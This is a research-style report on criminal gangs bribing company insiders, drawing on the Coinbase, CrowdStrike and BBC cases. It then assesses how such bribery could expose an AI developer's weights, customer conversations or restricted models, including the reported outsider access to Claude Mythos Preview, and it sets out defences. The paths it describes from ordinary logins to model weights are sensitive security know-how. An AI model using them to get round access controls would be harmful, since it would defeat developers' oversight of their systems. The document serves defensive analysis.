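On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and demanded money to keep them private. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission four days later, Coinbase (2025) reported that the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States. These workers had collected the information from internal systems they needed for their work. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to affected customers, put the demand at $20 million. The company refused to pay and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the attacker's arrest and conviction.

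The stolen data included customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, partly hidden bank account numbers, and images of passports and driver's licenses. The agents also took account balances, transaction histories, and some of the training material and internal messages that support staff could read. They did not get passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency), and they could not move customers' money themselves.

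A caller with this data could pass for a Coinbase employee and persuade customers to transfer their cryptocurrency. Someone calling himself "puffy party" told Fortune that he was one of the hackers. He said his team had bribed the agents and passed the data to other criminals who specialized in deceiving customers, and that the groups had agreed to split the proceeds. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that two security researchers found him credible and that Coinbase did not deny his screenshots were authentic. "Puffy party" attributed the theft to members of the Com, a loose community of mostly young, English-speaking criminals. According to Krebs, the groups behind Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters came from the same community.

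Coinbase's lawyers reported that "insider wrongdoing" had affected 69,461 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025). The company first estimated that the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million. It paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, according to its next annual report, quoted in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). The payments came to nearly $4,500 per affected person, though many may have lost nothing.

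### What the agents earned

The most detailed figures for the bribes come from a class-action lawsuit against TaskUs, a Texas-based outsourcing company that ran a support center for Coinbase in Indore, India. TaskUs says the allegations are entirely without merit.

The lawsuit alleges that one agent in Indore began stealing customer data in September 2024, and that the criminals paid her and others $200 per photograph of a customer's account. On some days she took as many as 200 photographs, according to the complaint. Weiss (2025) reported in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* that her phone eventually held data on more than 10,000 customers. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, so three photographs at the alleged price would have earned about a month's pay.

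These figures are hard to reconcile. The complaint estimates that the bribes totaled at least $500,000, according to CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K*. At $200 each, that would buy 2,500 photos, which one agent could have taken in 13 days at the alleged peak rate. A separate photo of every affected customer would have cost almost $14 million. Some photos may have shown several customers, or the criminals may have paid the full price only for customers worth robbing. But even at a tenth of the alleged price, an agent could have doubled a month's income with about 30 photos.

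The number of agents involved is also in dispute. Coinbase told customers that "a small number of individuals" were involved, and TaskUs says it found two. The lawsuit alleges that the first agent and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. The lawsuit, citing a former employee, alleges that it did so because it could not identify everyone involved. Dismissing so many people seems excessive if the company suspected only two, although it might have done this to reassure an important client.

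If the lawsuit's account of the recruiting is accurate, the first bribe bought the criminals photos and, much more usefully, a recruiter inside the building who could guess which colleagues needed money and speak to them privately.

The bribery probably extended beyond TaskUs. TaskUs said the same campaign had affected other companies that worked for Coinbase, and a person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that some of the attempts on other outsourcers had succeeded. TaskUs also alleged that Coinbase's own employees were involved. Coinbase's chief security officer, Philip Martin, appeared to accept this when he told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Edge Singapore, that the attackers had been bribing "Coinbase employees and contractors based in India".

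### How Coinbase found out

Coinbase said that in the months before the extortion email, its security monitoring had caught support staff opening customer data without a business need. It dismissed them and warned the customers whose information they might have seen. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the email arrived.

Five former TaskUs employees told Reuters that an agent in Indore was caught in January photographing her work screen with her own phone (Claims Journal, 2025). Three of the five, and another person familiar with the matter, said Coinbase learned of it immediately.

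Both accounts could be true, since there were several agents. Photographing a screen evades software that looks for copied files or unusual downloads, because the work computer records only that the agent opened a customer's account. An employer can still check whether the customers whose accounts an agent opened had asked for help. The phrase "without business need" suggests Coinbase did something like this.

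Accounts differ on how long the thefts lasted. Coinbase's notice in Maine dates the breach to 26 December 2024, three months later than the lawsuit. Molly White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry, quoted a security researcher who said several insiders had supplied data over a long period. The researcher's evidence was part of a wealthy customer's record, with dates from 7 to 10 February 2025. If the record is genuine, someone was still taking data after the January dismissals in Indore.

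Martin denied that the attackers had near-constant access and said Coinbase had cut off each agent as soon as it discovered the misuse. The campaign could still have been long, because the attackers could have bribed another agent each time Coinbase removed one. Thousands of people did similar work at several outsourcers, so a replacement might not have been hard to find.

In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in India had arrested a former customer service agent (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Armstrong thanked the police in Hyderabad and wrote "Another one down and more still to come" (Cluley, *Coinbase insider who sold customer data to criminals arrested in India*, 2026). Hyderabad is far from Indore, which fits the claim that the bribery involved more than one site, but the agent could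 have moved.

US prosecutors have also charged people with posing as Coinbase staff. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office announced a 31-count indictment against a 23-year-old man. A year after the arrest in Hyderabad, federal prosecutors charged a man from the Bronx with stealing more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase users (Waqas, 2026, *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*). It does not follow that either man used data from the bribed agents, because criminals can also find cryptocurrency owners through other leaks.

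### CrowdStrike and the $25,000 offer

CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects computer intruders, dismissed an insider in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen, The Stack reported, and the pictures ended up on the Telegram channel of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. CrowdStrike confirmed the dismissal in November. It said that its systems "were never compromised", that its customers had remained protected, and that it had turned the case over to law enforcement.

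Everything known about the money comes from the attackers. Members of ShinyHunters, one of the groups thought to make up Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, told the news site BleepingComputer that they had offered the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. Security Affairs' *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* repeated this claim. Unit 42 wrote that the group had "agreed to pay" the insider, while SecurityWeek wrote that the group reportedly claimed to have paid him. CrowdStrike's statement doesn't mention a bribe, so he may never have received the money.

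The attackers also said he had given them login cookies for CrowdStrike's single sign-on, which gives access to many of the company's applications with one login. The cookies would have been far more useful than screenshots, but the attackers said CrowdStrike had caught him before they could use them. Their account agrees with CrowdStrike's claim that nobody compromised its systems, and it is fairly believable because a gang that publicizes its successes has little reason to invent a failure.

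The offer was 25 to 50 times the lowest SIM-swap bribes the Cyber Safety Review Board had heard of, and equal to three to four years' pay for a support agent in Indore. It would have tempted a well-paid engineer much less, since he might earn that much in a few months and could lose his career by accepting. SecurityWeek noted that it was unclear whether the insider was an employee, a contractor or someone from a business partner, so his pay is hard to guess.

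A second, smaller case at Coinbase may involve the same gang. A contractor improperly viewed information about roughly 30 customers and lost the job, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*. BleepingComputer linked the incident to screenshots that Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted and soon deleted. Coinbase confirmed the misuse but did not say in its statement that anyone paid the contractor, so bribery is unconfirmed.

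### A share of the ransom

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters presents itself as a continuation of Lapsus$, and it also advertises for insiders. Krebs reported that in November 2025 the group offered employees of large companies a share of any ransom their employer paid. The offer spread on social media just as the CrowdStrike story broke, which probably made it look more credible.

A gang that offers a share of the ransom pays nothing in advance, so it can make the offer even if it has no money. The employee takes most of the risk, because many victims refuse to pay. Coinbase rejected the $20 million demand, so agents working for a share of that ransom would have earned nothing. The agents who sold photos could be paid whether or not Coinbase gave in. An employee who agrees to a share must also trust the gang to say how much it collected.

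A share of the ransom can still sound more attractive than a fixed payment. A tenth of $20 million would have been $2 million, 80 times the offer to the CrowdStrike insider. That might persuade someone with a good salary if they believed the ransom was likely to be paid and the gang was honest.

### The offer to a BBC journalist

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, received a similar offer in July 2025 and described it in a BBC article that September. A stranger contacted him on the messaging app Signal and offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along to find out how the recruiters worked.

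The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a ransomware group, and soon raised the offer to 25 percent. He said the ransom could reach tens of millions, and that employees at other companies had already accepted such deals. To win Tidy's trust, he offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000. He also asked technical questions about the BBC's network. He wanted Tidy to run some code on his work laptop and report the result. The recruiter seems to have thought Tidy had much more access to the BBC's systems than a reporter would.

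After about three days, Tidy began to stall while he arranged to speak to the BBC's security staff. The recruiter grew impatient and set a deadline. Tidy's phone then filled with login prompts, a tactic known as MFA fatigue that Lapsus$ had also used. He approved none of them and called the security team, which cut off his access to BBC systems as a precaution. The recruiter later apologized, said his team had been testing the login page, and insisted that the offer still stood. When Tidy did not answer for several days, the recruiter deleted the account.

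Tidy never received any money, so his account shows how a criminal makes an offer but not how often such offers succeed. The recruiter mentioned other willing employees as part of a sales pitch. The login prompts show that the attackers treated bribery and deception as two ways of getting the same login. An employee who hesitates, or who ignores an offer without reporting it, may become the target of an ordinary attack within days.

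### What counts of recruitment notices measure

Several security companies watch criminal forums and messaging channels for offers to insiders. According to *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026), Intel 471's report *Insiders for Hire* analyzed 85 records. Of these, 45 concerned recruitment, 15 were claims to have an insider's access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that insiders supposedly made possible. The rest included offers of access and data, a guide to recruiting, and a complaint.

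Transportation was the most common industry in the sample, with 19 leads, followed by technology with 17 and telecommunications with 15. Intel 471 found that criminals wanted transportation workers who could locate, hold or reroute shipments. That help may let criminals steal goods, but it has little to do with breaking into a company's network, so not all 45 recruitment records were attempts to do what Lapsus$ did.

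Other counts are smaller. Intel 471 recorded 41 insider-related posts in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*. Only 19 sought an insider, while 14 came from people who claimed to have one already. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* reported that NordStellar, another threat-monitoring company, found 25 posts seeking insiders over 12 months, many of them aimed at staff of social media or cryptocurrency companies. These totals may overlap, because two companies watching the same forum could count the same post.

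Intel 471 promotes its monitoring service on the same page as its report on cloud insiders, and other companies that publish such figures sell similar products, so they benefit if customers think the threat is growing. Nisos' *The Insider Threat Digital Recruitment Marketplace* (2025) described a rapid increase in insider activity from 2019 to 2024, but a company can also find more posts by watching more channels. The companies' counts are surprisingly low given this incentive, which makes it less likely that they were inflated.

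A notice also doesn't show that a criminal succeeded in buying an insider's help. It may attract no replies, or only replies from fraudsters and undercover investigators. Someone who claims to have an insider may be lying to get a buyer's money. Intel 471 found criminals using or proposing escrow, staged payments and proof of access, which suggests that they often distrust each other. In the 2025 count of 19 attempts, one recruiter claimed in October to have gained an insider. This doesn't establish a success rate of one in 19, because the claim could be false and other recruiters may have succeeded without announcing it.

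The counts can also miss bribery. Help Net Security noted that much of the recruiting moves to private channels. The BBC offer arrived in a private message, and the agents in Indore allegedly recruited their colleagues at work, so a forum monitor would have seen neither. And because one public notice can reach a very large audience, even a complete list of notices would be a poor guide to how many employees received an offer.

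Notices are better evidence of what criminals are willing to pay. Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* reported that the security company Check Point had found offers of up to $15,000 for access to organizations such as Apple, Coinbase and the Federal Reserve. That is less than the CrowdStrike offer but far more than most stolen passwords cost. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* described a market with brokers and referral bonuses.

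### Whether bribery buys customer records or network access

The cases below include that of Kenneth Carter, an AT&T shop worker who sold his access to criminals carrying out SIM swaps. The Coinbase and AT&T cases are the clearest examples of bribery. The only evidence of the CrowdStrike payment is the attackers' own claim, and Tidy refused the offer he received.

| Case | Job | Money | What the attackers got | Outcome |
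|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, disclosed in May 2025 | Support agents in India | Allegedly $200 a photo | Customer records and some internal documents | Fraud against customers, dismissals and at least one arrest |
| AT&T, sentenced in September 2026 | Shop worker in Portland, Oregon | Payment for access | Use of AT&T's network for SIM swaps | Losses of nearly $600,000 and 16 months in prison |
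| CrowdStrike, October 2025 | Unclear | $25,000, according to the attackers | Screenshots and, by their account, login cookies | Dismissal before they could use the cookies |
| BBC, July 2025 | Journalist | 15 to 25 percent of a ransom | Nothing | The target reported the offer |

At Coinbase and AT&T, the insiders had ordinary jobs dealing with customers and sold what those jobs allowed them to see or do. Lapsus$ usually searched for more powerful accounts, but these criminals did not need to, because customer records and phone numbers were enough to rob people. CrowdStrike is the only case here in which an insider may have sold a way into a company's wider systems, and that attempt apparently failed.

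Bribery might mostly yield customer records because outsourcers employ many low-paid support agents, each of whom can open records that criminals can use immediately. Sergio Garcia, founder of the investigations company Tracelon, told Weiss and Roberts that these workers were the weakest point in the chain because they had an economic reason to accept bribes. Engineers with access to source code are fewer, earn more and have more to lose.

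But thefts of customer records are also easier to discover. Customers complain when callers know their balances, and an extortionist may send the company a sample of the stolen records. Someone who buys a login to copy source code can keep quiet, and investigators who find the login may classify it as stolen rather than sold. So the confirmed cases probably understate how often insiders sell network access.

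Recruiters want that access. The gang that approached the CrowdStrike insider asked for it, as did the man who contacted Tidy. The security company Group-IB found that some of the clusters known as Scattered Spider had recruited telecom insiders to help with unauthorized access (Mascellino, 2026, *Scattered Spider's Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective*). TrendAI has reported that insiders sell ready-made access, including to systems linked to governments, although it found that government insiders were the scarcest in the market. Together with Microsoft's finding that recruited employees gave Lapsus$ initial access, these reports are good evidence that some employees sell more than customer records. They do not show that this is common or that buyers usually reach source code.

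## Who at an AI developer could sell access, and to what

The support agents who took bribes at Coinbase could sell customer records because their jobs let them see those records. An AI developer has customers and support agents too, but it also has model weights, training code, unreleased models, and users' private conversations with its chatbots. Very few employees have access to all of these, and some of the people with access to one of them work for a supplier.

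### What each job could open

Developers divide access in different ways, so the table is a rough guide based on what each job requires. Each row assumes that an attacker has bought one login from someone in that job and has not yet used it to find other logins.

| Job | Probably within reach | Probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who train models | Training code, research results, internal chat, unreleased models and sometimes weights | Customer conversations; weights of models they do not work on |
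| Other software engineers | Product source code, internal chat and documents | Weights |
| IT and help-desk staff | Colleagues' accounts, by resetting their logins | Weights and training code, except through those accounts |
| Customer support agents | Customers' account details and some of their conversations | Weights and source code |
| Data-labeling contractors | Instructions, questions and answers for their own tasks | Weights, training code and most internal chat |
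| Evaluation contractors | Use of an unreleased model | A copy of its weights |
| Cloud and data-center staff | Servers and disks that hold weights or customer data | The contents, if the developer has encrypted them and keeps the keys |

An evaluation contractor types questions to a model and reads its answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the contractor's account at any time. If someone stole the weights and ran them on other hardware, the developer could not monitor that copy or shut it off.

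Of the jobs in the table, the help desk may be the most underrated risk. A bribed agent could skip the identity checks and reset a researcher's login for an attacker, who wouldn't have to trick the help desk as Lapsus$ usually did. The researcher would probably notice that the old password had stopped working, so the attacker might have only a few hours of access.

Cloud and data-center staff often work for another company, so the developer cannot choose or supervise them. Encryption limits what they can sell, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. A worker with deep control of a running server is therefore more dangerous than one who can only steal a disk.

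### Whether an ordinary login leads to the weights

If Lapsus$ had followed its usual pattern at an AI developer, it might have started with a support agent's account, searched the company wiki and chat for a password or cloud key, and used that to reach the servers where models run.

Attackers have used parts of this path successfully elsewhere. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had read companies' internal instructions for accessing their source code. Some attackers used stolen Amazon cloud credentials to take on the permissions of a server, then created temporary logins for users who did not exist. Others used a cloud provider's diagnostic tools to back up whole virtual machines. Any of these techniques could expose weights if the server had permission to read them.

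A developer can stop an ordinary employee's login from leading to the weights by keeping them in a separate system that such logins cannot open and that accepts connections only from approved machines. A password left in the company wiki then helps an intruder only if it also works in that system. Lapsus$ gave up on the outsourcer Iqor after days of trying to get past a simpler restriction on devices. The group would probably have failed to steal weights from a developer that isolated them well, but outsiders cannot easily tell which developers do.

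The size of a model's files would not necessarily prevent their theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The hackers who robbed EA said they had 780 gigabytes, and the Board lists a theft of 50 terabytes from a government agency, though its list includes attackers' own claims. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. That gives the developer time to notice, particularly if the server normally sends out only short answers to users' questions. Microsoft stopped Lapsus$ in the middle of a download.

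Isolation is imperfect because researchers constantly change the programs that train and run models, so new code has to get in. An attacker who cannot read the weights might be able to alter a program that reads them, without bribing anyone or even having a login at the developer. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The malicious code collected passwords and other credentials. It was removed within hours, but it had already affected thousands of companies. Nothing suggests that it reached any developer's weights.

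### What an extortion group could take instead

An extortion group can use anything the victim would pay to keep private, so it does not need the model weights. The Board found that some of the attackers it studied grabbed whatever they could quickly and sometimes missed more valuable data, so a group like that might never look for the weights.

Customer conversations are probably the most useful substitute. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal problems and unfinished work, so a gang could use the conversations to threaten the developer, its business customers or individual users. A support agent's login might be enough to read some of them, but copying them in bulk would usually require an account with broader access.

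An insider could also sell access to source code. Lapsus$ published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's, from more than 250 projects, according to the Board. Microsoft is an AI developer, so this may be the closest Lapsus$ came to attacking one, but the Board does not mention weights among the stolen files. At a company that specializes in AI, the code and research notes could show a competitor how to train a similar model. A gang might struggle to find a competitor willing to buy them, but it could threaten to publish them.

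Leaked internal chat can embarrass a company, and it may contain passwords for the next stage of the attack. Access to an unreleased model is harder to turn into money, because the developer can withdraw it. The attackers could still boast about the access or use the model to help with other break-ins.

Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so a small gang might find stolen weights more useful for extortion than for running the model itself. Threatening to publish them would be the most powerful threat, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

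### What suppliers can expose

The Cyber Safety Review Board found gaps in clients' risk planning, onboarding and contracts with outsourcers. These gaps would matter as much at an AI developer, because many of the logins in the table belong to suppliers' staff. Clients that kept their outsourcers after an attack also struggled to check whether the outsourcers met adequate standards, and had few ways to hold them to account.

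A client may not hear about a break-in at a supplier. The Board cited a 2022 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research group, in which only 34 percent of respondents believed a supplier would tell them about one. In the previous 12 months, more than half had suffered a breach that began at a supplier.

AI developers also rely on companies that supply training data, which the Board did not discuss. One of these, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A single contractor might see only a few tasks, but Mercor handles material that shows what several competing developers want their models to learn.

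In April 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was one of the companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. A gang using the Lapsus$ name claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of its data, including source code and database records. Nolan wrote that the samples the gang published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the gang had obtained them, but researchers at the security company Wiz said that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed on what its malicious code collected. Nobody has reported a bribe, and there is no good evidence that any of the teenagers from 2022 took part.

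Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Benzinga reported that OpenAI had not stopped its projects with Mercor but was checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. OpenAI said its users' data was unaffected.

The Mercor breach also exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and by late April the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over it, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some plaintiffs objected to the monitoring itself. Screenshots can help an employer catch a dishonest contractor, but if a supplier stores them, thieves may be able to steal images of a client's confidential tasks.

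### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

The Mercor breach apparently contributed to a second incident that month. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected testers. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the release. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic.

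The group also had to find the model, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they guessed its web address. According to Fortune (2026), they based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor. The contractor's credentials probably got the group into the right environment, and they used the leaked information to locate the model there.

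Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that the group had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier. It said there was no indication that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group had reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks.

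It is uncertain whether the contractor's employee deliberately let the others in. If so, the employee acted out of curiosity or friendship, since none of the reports mentions payment. Anthropic's model still ran on servers that outsiders did not control while the group used it, and the reports do not describe anyone copying the weights.

The group seems to have needed little access, which matters for an extortion group because someone who had bribed that employee could have used the same credentials. A contractor's login might cost far less to buy than an Anthropic researcher's, and this one would have opened one of the company's most restricted models.

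### Employees who took secrets for their own purposes

In the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The theft did not involve an extortion group. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The trade secrets it lists do not include model weights.

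Ding planned to use the material himself. By June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. He then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models, according to Business Today (2026). He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers argued that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

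A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

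Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

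The published accounts mention a job offer but do not describe anyone paying Ding for the documents, and he apparently meant to use them in his own business. His case is still a warning about detection, because he kept uploading files for almost a year despite being disorganized. He downloaded them to his own computer only in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. A paid insider instructed by professional criminals might be harder to detect.

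The case of Xuechen Li is less certain. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its chatbot Grok to take to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI the next month, accusing it of encouraging employees to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. In her view, xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

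xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again in June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. These rulings concerned OpenAI, and did not settle whether Li took anything.

Lin's reasoning also shows why it is hard to prove that a company bought secrets by hiring someone. xAI had objected to questions about candidates' past projects, but Lin considered them a routine part of hiring. She wrote that if such questions were enough for a lawsuit, employers could face liability whenever they asked about previous work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). A competitor can legally offer an engineer a large salary, so the offer is weaker evidence of wrongdoing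 than a gang's payment to an insider, which has no innocent explanation.

### Whether bribery would work at an AI developer

None of these four incidents involved a reported bribe. Ding acted for himself, and Li did too if xAI's allegation is true. Mercor was robbed. In the Mythos case, the contractor's employee either shared access, with no reported payment, or lost control of it. There is no well-known public case of an extortion group bribing an AI developer's staff. Such a bribe may have gone undetected, and Microsoft did not explain how Lapsus$ compromised its account in 2022.

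High pay is one reason to expect few such cases among researchers. Someone who cares only about money should refuse a bribe smaller than the income they would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a researcher earns $500,000 a year, would lose five years of that income, and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the bribe would have to exceed $250,000, ten times what the attackers said they had offered the CrowdStrike insider. For a support agent who earns $600 a month and would lose a year's pay, with the same chance of getting caught, just over $720 would be enough. That is less than the alleged price of four photographs in the Coinbase case.

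These figures are only illustrations, and they leave out prison, conscience and loyalty to colleagues. But they suggest that a gang with a few thousand dollars would do better to approach support agents and short-term contractors. A doctor or lawyer who labels data in the evenings may earn a good hourly rate, but losing that work would cost them little if their main job was safe. The threat of criminal charges or losing their professional license would deter them more.

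Researchers have another reason to refuse, because their jobs are scarce and anyone fired for selling access could not easily find similar work. Few people train the largest models, so news of a dismissal would spread further among them than it does among phone-company shop workers.

The main counterargument is that model weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so a buyer could justify a bribe large enough to tempt even a highly paid employee. An extortion group would rarely have that much money, but a government could easily pay it.

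Governments can also threaten an employee's relatives, or offer status, funding and a laboratory. In late 2023, Ding applied to a government-sponsored program in Shanghai for attracting talented people, according to the US Department of Justice. But the application was his own, and the judge found too little evidence that he had set out to help the Chinese government. His case is the best-known prosecution of its kind, but it is weak evidence that states recruit insiders at AI developers.

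High salaries also don't deter people who are motivated by something other than money. Ding wanted to run his own company, and the people who got into Mythos seem to have wanted to try a new model. An AI developer may have employees who oppose its work or believe that everyone should have its models, and they might give away access even if they wouldn't sell it.

The Lapsus$ method seems most likely to work against support agents and suppliers, where it could give attackers customer conversations, training data or the use of an unreleased model. It is much less likely to get them model weights if the developer isolates those. But a gang that paid $1,000 for a contractor's login and got no further could sell it to a buyer with more skill and patience. Criminals routinely resell access, and the Board warned that nation-states were already copying attacks on outsourcers.

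## Measures against bribery for AI developers

An AI developer can try to stop bribes from succeeding by vetting the people it hires, making offers easy to report, limiting what one employee can open, and watching for data leaving the company. Login checks alone are not enough, because an employee who has sold access will pass most of them for the attacker.

### Vetting

A background check can find convictions, false names and invented employers. It is less useful against bribery, because someone who accepts a first bribe may have a clean record. It also misses later changes, and an employee who was financially comfortable when hired may be in debt two years later.

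*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that conventional background checks and identity verification may not keep out capable people working for foreign states. It recommends stronger vetting and clearances for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. These measures would help most against infiltrators, who intend to steal when they apply, and less against Lapsus$'s approach of recruiting people whom a company had already hired and trusted.

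*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protection against the most capable governments, sorts staff into five levels by how sensitive their access is. People at the lowest level get baseline checks, while those at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. The standard describes the scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, but leaves open whether companies can do enough without government help.

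Thorough vetting is slow and intrusive. To find out who might be tempted by money, an employer would have to ask about debts, gambling and family troubles, and would turn away some honest people. That may be acceptable for a few dozen employees who can access model weights, but it is hard to justify for thousands of support agents.

Higher pay would not solve the problem either. The previous section's rough calculation suggests that doubling a support agent's pay from $600 to $1,200 a month would raise the smallest tempting bribe from about $720 to $1,440, which a gang could still easily afford.

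### Reporting an offer

The Tesla employee and the BBC journalist both reported the offers they received, and neither attack succeeded. But an employee who has already replied to a recruiter, perhaps out of curiosity, may be afraid to tell anyone. The recruiter can then threaten to expose the conversation. A developer can prevent this by promising in advance not to punish employees who replied, as long as they report the offer before giving anything away.

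A developer can also pay employees to report bribe offers. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), described an insider-threat program that would teach employees about the risk and give them incentives to report it. A reward can be much smaller than the bribe and still be attractive, since the employee can keep it without fear of prison. Some people might invent offers to collect the reward, so the security team should pay only for messages it can check.

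Reporting is especially effective against a recruiter who approaches many people. If only 5 percent of employees would report an offer, a recruiter who contacted 50 would still have a 92 percent chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A careful recruiter would lower that chance by contacting fewer people. After a report, the company could warn its other employees, and the police could investigate while the recruiter was still expecting a reply.

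This measure barely slows work or reduces privacy, and it probably increases trust. It does little to stop an employee who wants the money and keeps quiet, so a developer also has to limit what such a person can sell.

### Fewer people with access

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, examines how attackers could steal AI models. In a newsletter about the report, RAND listed steps developers could take right away, including reducing the number of people authorized to access weights, setting up insider-threat programs, and having outside teams simulate attacks.

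In a simple model, the more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one will accept a bribe. Suppose that each of *N* people with access would accept an offer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 63 percent for 1,000 people and 4.9 percent for 50.

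If the theft requires two accomplices, the chance that at least two people accept is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), or about 0.12 percent for 50 people. The table shows how the results change with *p*.

| Chance that one person accepts (*p*) | At least one of 1,000 | At least one of 50 | At least two of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 4.9% | 0.12% |
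| 1% | More than 99.9% | 39% | 8.9% |

The values of *p* are only illustrations. Prosecutions and counts of recruitment notices don't show how many employees would accept a bribe, and that number must depend on the sum, the job and how the recruiter asks. The model also assumes that everyone receives an offer. The comparison between 1,000 people and 50 is more reliable than any single figure, because when the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of people.

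A recruiter could respond to a shorter list by offering each person on it more money. But for the risk among 50 people to return to 63 percent, *p* would have to rise to about 2 percent, 20 times its original value.

The estimates also assume that people act independently, and the figure for two accomplices is especially sensitive to this assumption. Colleagues talk to each other, and the lawsuit over the Coinbase thefts alleges that a bribed agent recruited others. If a lone accomplice among the 50 could persuade a colleague one time in ten, the chance of finding two would be about 0.6 percent, five times the estimate that assumes independence.

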